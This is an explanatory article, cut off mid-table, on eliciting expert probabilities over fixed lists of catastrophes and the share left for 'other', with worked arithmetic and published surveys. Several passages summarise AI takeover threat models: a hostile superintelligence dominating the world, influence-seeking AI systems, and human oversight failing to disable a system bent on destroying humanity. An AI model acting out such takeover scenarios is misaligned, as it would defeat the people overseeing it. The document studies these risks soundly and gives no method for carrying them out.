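# Eliciting expert probabilities over a fixed list of catastrophic scenarios, with a share kept for what is not listed

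## What it means to spread probability over a list of catastrophes

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject for their judgement about something uncertain, usually as a probability. Researchers who study catastrophic risk often give experts a scenario list, a fixed set of outcomes such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, to judge one by one. Many lists end with a catch-all option, "other", which covers every outcome the list does not name. Reports give the answers as percentages, which readers compare, add up and use to rank risks. Whether these uses are valid depends on the exact question the experts answered.

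### One expert, three scenarios and "other"

Suppose that a survey concerns a catastrophe that kills at least a billion people before 2100. Its list names nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and an AI system that escapes human control, and then offers "other". One expert thinks that such a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. Her full set of answers looks like this:

| Outcome | Probability by 2100 | Probability, given that a catastrophe happens |
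|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 40% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 30% |
| AI system out of control | 1% | 10% |
| Other | 2% | 20% |
| No such catastrophe | 90% | – |

Her 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly she believes something. It is not a frequency, because there is no long run of comparable centuries in which to count catastrophes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the classic definition in terms of betting. Her probability for an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. At 10%, a ticket that pays one dollar is worth ten cents to her. Because winnings from a bet on the end of the world are hard to enjoy, it is safer to read the definition as the price she regards as fair, whether or not she ever bets.

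The right-hand column holds conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened, and the standard formula is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

For nuclear war this gives 4% divided by 10%, or 40%. Multiplying 40% by 10% leads back to 4%.

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. The three basic rules are that no probability is negative, that the probability of some outcome occurring is 100%, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add. Suppose the list defines nuclear war and an engineered pandemic as mutually exclusive, and an expert gives 4% to the first and 3% to the second, but only 5% when asked about "nuclear war or an engineered pandemic". A bettor can buy a ticket from her for 5 cents that pays a dollar if either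 happens, then sell her a separate dollar ticket on each for 4 cents and 3 cents. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and he keeps 2 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they use it to argue that a rational person's probabilities must be coherent.

This test is easy to pass. A colleague who gives the AI scenario 97% of the conditional probability and each of the other options 1% is just as coherent as she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares coherence to consistency among ordinary beliefs, which can fit together and still be far from the truth.

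The probabilities of the four options in the right-hand column add to 100% because the options form a partition, a list whose outcomes exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The catch-all guarantees coverage by definition, but making the outcomes exclusive requires a rule for cases that fit two entries, such as the rule that the earliest cause decides. For example, an AI system might escape control and launch nuclear missiles. Without a rule, adding the entries' probabilities counts some futures twice, since for overlapping outcomes P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

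"Other" is still harder to judge than the listed scenarios in the partition. Our expert can picture a nuclear war and weigh evidence about it, but she has little to go on when she sets her 20% for "other". That figure covers dangers she knows of that are missing from the list, such as an asteroid impact, and dangers that no one has conceived of. The probability deliberately kept for this catch-all is called the reserve.

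### Dividing, estimating and grading

Surveys collect three kinds of answers that look alike in a table of results. Experts may divide 100% among mutually exclusive scenarios, assuming a catastrophe has happened. They may give each scenario its own unconditional probability. Or they may rate their concern or confidence in words or points.

Dividing 100% among the scenarios compares their likelihoods, which can help a research group decide which ones to study more closely. It doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. A sceptic who puts the total risk at 0.1% can give the same 40, 30, 10 and 20 as our expert, although his probability of a nuclear catastrophe is then 0.04%, one hundredth of hers. Changes over time are also easy to misread. Because the total is fixed, an expert who becomes more worried about AI has to take points from something else, so her share for pandemics can fall even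 if she is no less worried about them.

An unconditional probability can be compared with risks outside the list. A planner can also multiply it by the expected severity of the event, which is not possible with a share of a 100% total. However, its value depends on the date and the threshold of harm. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports such estimates from participants at a conference in Oxford, who gave their best guesses for eight kinds of disaster before 2100, each at three levels of harm. For pandemics, both the estimates and their order changed with the level of harm. The median probability of a pandemic that kills at least a million people was 60% for a natural disease and 30% for an engineered one. For human extinction, the medians were 0.05% for a natural disease and 2% for an engineered one.

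Separate estimates cannot simply be turned into shares, or subtracted from the total to give a figure for "other". In the Oxford survey, the eight medians for extinction add to 17.58%, and the median for the overall risk of extinction was 19%. The difference of about 1.4 points is not a reserve for unlisted dangers. The list contained "all wars" as well as "all nuclear wars", so part of the sum counts twice. Group medians also need not combine in the way one person's probabilities should. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, point out that multiplying a group's median probability of superintelligent AI by its median probability that such AI causes extinction can give a figure far from the group's median for the combined event. The respondents clearly thought the list was incomplete. When Sandberg and Bostrom invited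 additions, respondents wrote in totalitarian world government, climate disasters, comet impacts and physics experiments, and several simply added "other risks".

Unlike a probability, a concern grade of 4 out of 5 may mix likelihood with severity, and perhaps with a feeling that nobody is dealing with the problem. The grades give only an order, so a 4 is not twice a 2. They also don't have to add up to any total, so they can't be checked for coherence as probabilities can. Grades of confidence describe the evidence behind a judgement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses one set of terms for likelihood and another for confidence, a separation that Beard and colleagues approve of. An expert can then report a probability of 40% and add that she has low confidence in the figure.

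A confidence scale can fail to separate low confidence from a lack of knowledge or expertise. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, on two flame retardants, the experts complained that the lowest available grade was "very low confidence". They had wanted a box for "I don't know" or "out of my expertise". Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers verbal terms inadequate on their own for describing uncertainty.

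Numbers do not guarantee precision either. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes asking people on a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport, a trip of 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. O'Hagan notes that this was one small sample, but it suggests that people who write "95%" may mean little more than "very likely".

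### Why researchers ask experts, and why nobody can mark the answers

An analyst would estimate the probability of a car accident or house fire by counting past cases. Global catastrophes have few past cases or none, and the record is skewed because a disaster that wiped out humanity would have left nobody to record it, however probable it was. Researchers can use models in place of data, but only as far as they agree on what to put into them. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on modified influenza viruses sets off a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of biosecurity, yet they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

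In the literature that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or formal argument, including every source on the threat from AI. The case for asking for such opinions openly, and by a set procedure, is that policy sometimes has to be made before there is conclusive evidence. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls formal elicitation one of the only options in that situation. Morgan says in a set of slides, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, that it should not be treated as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

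A harder objection is that some topics may have no experts in the relevant sense. Someone can know a great deal about viruses and have no basis for a number about the end of civilisation. Beard and colleagues report that David Manheim met a version of this problem when he asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They disputed that this could ever happen, so he asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. After that he got useful answers and a fair degree of agreement. One specialist still disagreed, but could now give a reason, which was that public health measures would always suffice. The specialists had relevant knowledge that they hadn't used when asked the bare question, though the episode doesn't show that the resulting numbers were right.

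Experts' skill at judging the probability of catastrophes is hard to test because there are so few outcomes to check, whereas weather forecasters can learn from the outcomes of thousands of forecasts. The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If no nuclear catastrophe happens by 2100, an expert who said 4% scores 0.0016 and one who said 1% scores 0.0001. Both scores are close to the perfect score of 0, and one non-event is poor evidence about which expert judged better. Conditional shares are even harder to test, because they can't be scored unless the catastrophe happens. Skill on shorter-term questions is an uncertain guide to skill on these. Beard and colleagues report that the forecasters whom the Good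 Judgment Project selected for their accuracy did markedly less well on questions more than twelve months ahead.

### From missile silos to AI scenarios

Listing the ways in which things can go wrong, and then attaching probabilities, began as an engineering technique. According to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 to assess the safety of the launch control system for the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. A fault tree starts from one undesired event and works backwards through its causes. An "or" gate means that any one of several faults is enough, and an "and" gate means that all of them must occur. If a system fails when part A fails together with part B or part C, and the parts fail independently, then

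P(failure) = P(A) × [P(B) + P(C) − P(B) × P(C)].

Adoption of the method was uneven. According to Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low probability of success that NASA became reluctant to use numbers of this kind until the Challenger accident of 1986. Nuclear regulators were more willing to use it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) mentions a course in system safety that had trained more than 200 staff and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 1975. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive", because the analyst includes only those that seem realistic. Psychologists had already studied that kind of gap in a 1978 paper, by removing branches from a fault tree and observing how people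 treated "all other problems".

Asking people for probabilities has a separate origin. The philosopher Frank Ramsey set out the theory of probability as degree of belief in 1926. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation devised the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. In the 1960s and 1970s analysts began to take Ramsey's theory seriously as an aid to decisions.

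Catastrophe surveys take their lists from the engineers and their numbers from this second tradition. The Oxford survey of 2008 is an early example. The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact* went further by listing "Unknown Consequences" as one of the twelve. For AI, polling experts and averaging their answers became the dominant method, and in one such survey in 2021, researchers divided probability among five AI scenarios and "other".

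An engineer derives the branches of a fault tree from the design of a machine, and can often look up how frequently a valve fails. Catastrophe surveys borrow the idea of a fault tree but lack this grounding, because their scenarios come from whatever the field has been discussing and all their numbers come from judgement.

### The steps of an elicitation

Researchers first choose the scenarios, define each one and state any condition that applies. O'Hagan insists that every expert accept the definitions before anyone gives a number, since otherwise the experts may be answering different questions.

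The survey designers next choose a scale (percentages, ranges, points or words) and decide whether the entries must add to 100%. They can then leave out the catch-all and invite additions to the list, as Sandberg and Bostrom did, or include it and let each expert decide how much to reserve.

Each expert then answers privately. The amount of help they get varies widely. In 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop in which five experts judged how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035. Training, a practice round and a review of the evidence took the whole morning, and the experts began work on the actual quantity at 14:15. They then compared their private answers and argued about the differences. The Oxford survey, by contrast, was an informal questionnaire circulated at a conference.

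The last step is pooling, which combines the experts' separate answers into one set of probabilities using a formula such as an average. Discussion can also produce a single set if the experts reach a joint judgement. O'Hagan raises the awkward question of whose probabilities these are. The average of five experts' probabilities may not match what any of them believes.

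## Writing the list and the condition

Before experts give any numbers, survey designers have to write the scenario list and, if they want conditional probabilities, the condition. Mistakes at this stage affect every later figure, and better pooling doesn't repair them.

### Where the scenarios come from

The easiest way to draw up a list is to take the scenarios that people in the field already discuss. Experts will then have thought about most of the entries, but the list will omit any danger that nobody has written about. Adapting an existing taxonomy has much the same weakness. *The AI risk repository* (2024) bases its classification of the causes of AI risks on a scheme that Yampolskiy published in 2016, partly because other papers cited it often. Yampolskiy combines two stages (before and after deployment) with four causes (someone's intent, a mistake, the environment or the system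 itself), which gives eight pathways to a dangerous system.

Designers can instead divide up all the possibilities with a series of questions, so that every outcome falls into some branch. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of harms AI could do to whole societies, is a decision tree of this kind with six types of risk. One type covers harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible. The other five differ in what the technology's creators intended and how well the technology serves that intention. Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans into five groups. Four cover killing intended by a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system, and the fifth covers events without an intent to kill.

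A tree like this leaves no gaps, but its branches can overlap, since a state and an AI system might both intend to kill. Broad branches are also hard to judge. "No intent to kill" includes every unintended route to extinction, even those nobody has thought of, so an expert has little more to go on than she would with "other".

### The 2021 survey of AI scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, used a short list of well-known scenarios. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, some independently and others at organisations such as Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute. Of these, 75 replied. The respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. On that assumption they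 gave a probability for each of five scenarios and for "other scenarios". Clarke and colleagues chose the five because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussions, and described them roughly as follows:

| Scenario | Description |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future then holds very little of what we value. |
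| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Training accidentally produces several AI systems that seek influence. They then fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future for good. |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future. Cases that fit either scenario above don't count. |
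| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, who cause the catastrophe by deliberate acts such as the use of nuclear weapons. Without those developments there would have been no catastrophe. |
| Misuse | One or more actors cause the catastrophe by misusing AI on purpose. Misuse in a war that AI brought about doesn't count. |

The first label refers to a book by Nick Bostrom, and the next two to an essay by Paul Christiano. Clarke and colleagues later decided that the label "Superintelligence" was a mistake, because Bostrom's book contains many scenarios.

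The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other". An equal split among six options would give 16.7% each, so these averages may partly reflect equal-share pull, the tendency of respondents to make their probabilities closer to equal across the options.

However, most individual respondents did not see the scenarios as equally likely. Nearly all of them (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% did so for at least three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The average distance of the answers from their mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the option. For comparison, Clarke and colleagues note that it would have been about 28 points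 if the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option.

The respondents' median confidence in their own numbers was 2, on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die). Some described what they had in mind under "other", and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for further scenarios and study the known ones in more detail. The comments support that conclusion better than the 20% does, because they describe scenarios missing from the list.

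*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the full, unpublished paper, adds that people tended to slightly favour scenarios from their own field. Those in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried more about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. The difference was roughly 15% against 10%. A survey that invited more policy specialists would probably have produced somewhat different averages from the same list.

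The blog post also gives the respondents' estimates of the total risk, which ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. A 20% share for "other" could therefore mean an unconditional probability of 0.02% for one respondent and 20% for another.

### Overlaps and an unclear condition

Only two of the five descriptions exclude cases that belong under another entry. If a terrorist group deliberately built a single AI system with hostile goals, and the system took over the world, that would be misuse, but it would also fit "Superintelligence". One respondent might count it under misuse, another might count it under "Superintelligence", and a third might give some probability to both.

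The published averages can't show how often this happened. The six means add to between 100% and 115%, although they would add to exactly 100% if every respondent had divided 100% among all six options. Overlap could explain an excess, but so could missing answers. Clarke and colleagues told respondents to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, so the means may come from different groups of people. The six medians add to between 70% and 82.5%, but medians need not add to 100% even when every individual's answers do.

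Readers soon used the figures for purposes that the overlaps make doubtful. One reader entered the six medians in a database of existential risk estimates the day after publication. In 2023 another, Maxime Riche, matched each scenario to a field of research and used the probabilities to compare the importance of the fields. Clarke advised against this because the respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and a single field could reduce several risks at once. Better cooperation between countries, for example, might prevent both a war and a loss of control over AI. Riche replied that the overlaps didn't seem very large, particularly between the three scenarios of AI systems out of control and the two of war and misuse, but neither he nor Clarke had data that could settle the point.

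The condition caused a separate problem. Clarke and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader commented under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that this seemed to include some catastrophes in which AI played no part. If nobody had built a human-level AI by 2050 and a nuclear war then destroyed civilisation, the war would count as a catastrophe due to AI if a well-designed AI could have prevented it. A respondent wrote that they had been unsure whether to include such cases. The survey team replied that they had meant to include them and should have said so in the instructions, though they guessed that most participants had never thought of the issue.

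The effect on the answers can be large. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 6% chance of an AI takeover, a 2% chance of catastrophic misuse and a 2% chance of some other catastrophe that AI directly causes. Her conditional shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. She also sees a 5% chance of a catastrophe that better use of AI would have averted. If she includes it, the total rises from 10% to 15%. The extra 5 points must go to "other", because the war scenario on the list covers only wars that AI helped cause. Her shares become 40%, 13% and 47%, so her share for "other" more than doubles although her beliefs haven't changed. The 20% median for "other" in 2021 may be partly due to respondents who read the condition this way.

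A precise condition also needs a date and an assumption about what people will do to prevent the catastrophe. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the median estimate of the total risk was about 5% for the next 50 years, and about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it. Public estimates of "doom" from AI often don't specify these. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean an existential catastrophe, extinction or a permanent loss of power. One expert's 20% and another's 50% may therefore be estimates of different things.

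Since 2021, researchers have produced more systematic lists, including those in *TASRA* and by Critch and Tsimerman, and surveys of separate risks, such as a 2026 Delphi study of 24 of them. But there are practical limits to how long a list can be. One commenter on the 2021 survey was building scenarios from "dimensions", such as how fast AI improves, with three or four settings for each. This gave tens of millions of possible combinations, so the commenter planned to have experts rank the individual settings and use the rankings to narrow the set. Slow catastrophes are also hard to list. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a distinction, suggested to them by Kate Vredenburgh, between "decisive" risks that strike all at once and "accumulative" ones that build up over time. A list that sorts catastrophes by a single cause has no obvious place for a slow decline to which misuse, faulty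 systems and conflict all contribute.

### Three ways to get a figure for "other"

The direct way to keep a share for unlisted scenarios is to put "other" on the list and ask for its probability, as Clarke and colleagues did. The expert then has to think about what the list omits, and her answer for "other" is still available if she gets a listed scenario wrong. But she must give a probability for scenarios she can't describe.

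Alternatively, the designers can ask for the total risk separately and subtract the listed risks from it. The expert never has to judge "other" as such. The remainder is meaningful only if the total and the parts come from the same person, refer to the same date and level of harm, and don't overlap. The survey that Sandberg and Bostrom ran in Oxford in 2008 shows how much can go wrong. These are all its medians for disasters before 2100, with the sums added:

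| Cause of the deaths | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
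| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| *Sum of the eight* | *273%* | *72%* | *17.58%* |
| Overall risk | – | – | 19% |

Molecular nanotechnology refers to hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom report an overall risk only for extinction, so the listed risks can be subtracted from a total only in the last column, which leaves about 1.4 percentage points. Nuclear wars are also part of "all wars", and counting them only once raises the remainder to 2.4 points. Armies might also use nanotech weapons in a war. If such wars made up the other 3 points of "all wars", those points would also be counted twice, and the remainder would be 5.4. The share left for "other" therefore varies almost fourfold depending on how the scenarios are defined, which the respondents never had to settle.

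Because the remainder is small, a small error in the medians can also change it by a large proportion. If the overall median had been 18% instead of 19%, the simple remainder would have fallen from 1.4 points to 0.4. The medians are uncertain because Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If many did, the true medians were lower.

Respondents' suggested additions show how hard it is to keep a list free of overlap. One was a high-tech war against societies that depend on computers, which already falls under "all wars". Another was bad crisis management, which could make any disaster on the list worse but isn't a separate disaster.

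The third option is to leave the catch-all unstated. If experts must divide 100% among the named scenarios, they effectively give "other" a probability of zero, and its share goes to the named scenarios. A respondent who would have given 20% to "other" and 16% to each of five scenarios would now give each scenario 20%. If experts judge each scenario separately and nobody asks for a total, their answers contain no information about unlisted scenarios.

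Asking for the total, the parts and "other" takes a little longer but provides a check. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, an expert who puts the total risk at 10%, the listed scenarios at 9% combined and "other" at 3% has contradicted herself, and she can decide which figure to change. If "other" were instead calculated by subtracting the listed scenarios from the total, she would appear to put the risk from unlisted causes at 1%.

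### Why separate risks must not be added

The probabilities in the first column of the Oxford table sum to 273%, which isn't a mistake by the respondents. The total can exceed 100% because a war and a pandemic can each kill a million people in the same century. For the same reason, a sum below 100%, such as the 72% in the next column, can't be assumed to be a probability.

What someone who adds such figures usually wants is the probability that at least one of the events happens. The separate probabilities don't determine it, because it also depends on how far the events tend to happen together. They only set limits. For events with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

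the largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ the sum of all the pᵢ, or 100% if the sum is greater.

The lower limit applies when all the less likely events happen only in futures in which the most likely one does. The upper limit applies when the events overlap as little as possible. If they are independent, meaning that none of them makes any other more or less likely, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

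*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, gives minimum probabilities of a catastrophic outcome within five years of roughly 10% for 18 of the risks and 5% for the other 6. These figures sum to 210%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 89%. If they overlap as much as possible, it is only 10%, because the 18 likelier risks always happen together and the other 6 happen in half of those cases.

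A world in which the risks share a common cause falls between these extremes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development goes badly in general. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance and each of the 6 has a 25% chance; otherwise, none of them happens. Each risk still has its original probability of 10% or 5%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now almost exactly 20%.

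Independence is a poor assumption for risks from the same technology, because something like weak regulation could make many of them more likely at once. Some entries may also overlap. A cyberattack by a highly capable AI system could count as both a "dangerous capability" and a cyberattack. A newspaper that reported an 89% chance of catastrophe from these figures would have reached that number mainly by assuming independence.

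The sum is the expected number of listed events, which is 2.1 in all three cases above. If the risks coincide, 2.1 is the average over a 90% chance of no catastrophe and a 10% chance of about 21 at once.

### Lists of ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and list the ways in which humanity could survive AI. They describe four "survival stories":

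- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- With alignment, such systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- With oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity perishes only if all four fail. The probability that they all fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on down the list. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

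Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that a list of survival stories may be incomplete. He imagines a future with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile and beyond human control, in which each system's rivals prevent it from taking over. Humanity survives, though there is no plateau, the hostile systems are not aligned, and people exercise no oversight in the usual sense. Because leaving out such a story makes the risk look too high, Dung treats an estimate from survival stories as an upper bound. He treats an estimate from a list of failures as a lower bound, since that list may omit routes to catastrophe, and he recommends using both estimates.

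The arithmetic supports him on omissions. Let U be the probability that all the listed survival stories fail, and s the chance that an unlisted one then saves humanity. The true risk is U × (1 − s), which can't be more than U. Now let L be the probability of a catastrophe by a listed route, and r the probability of one by unlisted routes only. The true risk is also L + r, which can't be less than L. If U is 6.25% and s is 20%, the true risk is 5%. If the listed routes to catastrophe account for four of those five percentage points, L is 4%, and the true risk lies between L and U.

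An upper bound on risk calculated from a list of survival stories can be too low if the listed stories are misjudged. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that people would probably use AI to oversee AI, so half of the possible methods of oversight might require an aligned system. Those methods are unavailable once alignment has failed, which lowers the chance that oversight succeeds from 50% to 25%. The product then rises from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) Even with an unlisted story that has a 20% chance of saving humanity, the risk would be 7.5%, which is above the supposed upper bound of 6.25%. Grossi admits that his figures rest on a controversial principle, which assigns equal probabilities to options when there is no reason to prefer one. But the objection holds even if his figures are wrong, because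 overestimating the chance that a listed survival story succeeds makes the bound too low. With a list of failures, simply adding the probabilities of overlapping routes makes the estimated risk too high. Dung avoids this by adjusting each route's probability for the routes already counted.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound and are happy to add Dung's case as a fifth story, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the problem to judging whether a friend may skip a party. Once you have considered illness, a better party and a missing babysitter, it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason you hadn't thought of.

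The comparison offers limited reassurance, because a small omission causes a larger relative error when the outcome being estimated is unlikely. Suppose the listed reasons give the friend an 80% chance of coming, and unlisted reasons account for about 3% of the cases in which he stays away. His true chance of coming is still above 79%. In the survival model with four chances of 50%, the listed stories cover 93.75% of futures. An unlisted story that leads to survival in half of the remaining futures accounts for only about 3% of all survival, yet it cuts the risk from 6.25% to 3.125%. Cappelen and colleagues could therefore be right that their stories cover most of the ways to survive and still estimate twice the true risk. They also have much less experience to draw on when listing ways to survive powerful AI than when listing reasons a friend might miss a party.

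Adding "any other way to survive" to the list makes it complete by definition, but Dung thinks this solves nothing, because an estimate improves only if the person making it has considered the missing futures, and nobody can judge a group of futures without some idea of what is in it. Grossi shows how unstable such a judgement can be. He gives the catch-all a 50% chance of success, which lowers the risk from 6.25% to 3.125%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk drops to 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, and that the same probably goes for the total risk. He goes too far in ruling out a range for the total risk, which stays between zero and 6.25% whatever the catch-all contains, as long as the four original judgements are sound.

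Dung also suggests checking whether the lower bound from a list of failures exceeds the upper bound from a list of survival stories. If it does, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This test works only if both lists concern the same catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, but not the mere loss of political control to AI. In their reply, they acknowledge that a race to build AI could start a nuclear war between the United States and China before any AI system became extremely powerful, and that their paper doesn't cover this. The 2021 survey counted such a war as a catastrophe due to AI if it was severe enough. A lower bound based on the 2021 scenarios could therefore exceed an upper bound based on the survival stories even if both estimates were correct.

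## How the response scale changes the answer

Two surveys can name the same scenarios under the same condition and still get different numbers, because one asks for a percentage and the other offers boxes to tick. For a risk near 30% the difference is usually small. For the low probabilities that many experts give to catastrophes, it can be enormous. Suppose an expert believes that one scenario has a probability of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. An analyst might record her belief in any of these ways:

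| Format | What she does | What the analyst may record |
|---|---|---|
| Free percentage | Types a number | 0.05%, or 1% if she avoids decimals |
| "1 in N" | Fills in N | 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 1,000 if she rounds |
| Bins | Ticks "under 5%" | 2.5%, the midpoint of the bin |
| Points | Spreads 100 points over several outcomes | 0 or 1 point |
| Verbal grade | Ticks "very unlikely" | No number |

The 1% is 20 times her belief, and the midpoint of the bin is 50 times her belief.

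### Percentages and "1 in N"

An expert who can type any percentage will probably choose a round one. Rounding 23% to 25% does little harm, but rounding 0.05% to 1% makes the estimate 20 times larger, and someone who regards 1% as the smallest serious percentage will do this for every rare event on the list. Another expert may round the same belief down to zero, which rules the event out. A respondent with no idea may write 50%, since "fifty-fifty" is a common way of saying "I don't know". Unless the survey has a separate "don't know" box, an analyst can't tell that answer from a considered estimate of 50%.

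The Forecasting Research Institute found that the response format had a very large effect in surveys of the public, which it ran alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, specialists and practised forecasters estimated risks to humanity. When 912 college graduates answered the public survey in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. The graduates were mostly from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute.

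In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. It also showed them ten examples of known probabilities. These included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning at some point in one's life, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. The medians fell by a factor of more than half a million:

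| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In percentages, the graduates seemed almost as worried as the tournament's experts, whose median for extinction was 6%, but in odds they seemed to dismiss the risk. The median for AI changed much less relative to the median for extinction as a whole, from 40% of it in the first survey to 50% in the second. This ratio of group medians is a rough measure, but it suggests that people's views on which risks are larger may be steadier than their views on how large each risk is.

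The follow-up can't show why the estimates fell, because the institute both replaced percentages with "1 in X" and added examples of probabilities, some of them very low. Those examples could have acted as anchors, pulling answers towards them. The new median for extinction was only slightly lower than one of the examples, a newborn's chance of becoming president. The respondents had also answered once already, and may have thought they were being asked to reconsider.

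To separate the effect of the unit from the effect of the examples, a study would need four randomly assigned groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples. The institute's surveys cover only percentages without examples and odds with examples. Readers who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the tournament report, disagreed about the likely result. One expected the examples of rare events to matter more than the unit, and proposed showing some people those examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and showing others odds with everyday examples, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. Another expected the unit to matter even with few examples, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections.

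The effect of a single anchor is easier to isolate. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people recruited through a student newspaper advertisement to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly correct. After excluding four people with extreme answers, the researchers had 39 people in the first group and 31 in the second.

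The group with the larger anchor gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Its typical estimate was about twice as high, and for the rarest causes the difference was larger:

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimate with the anchor of 50,000 | Estimate with the anchor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
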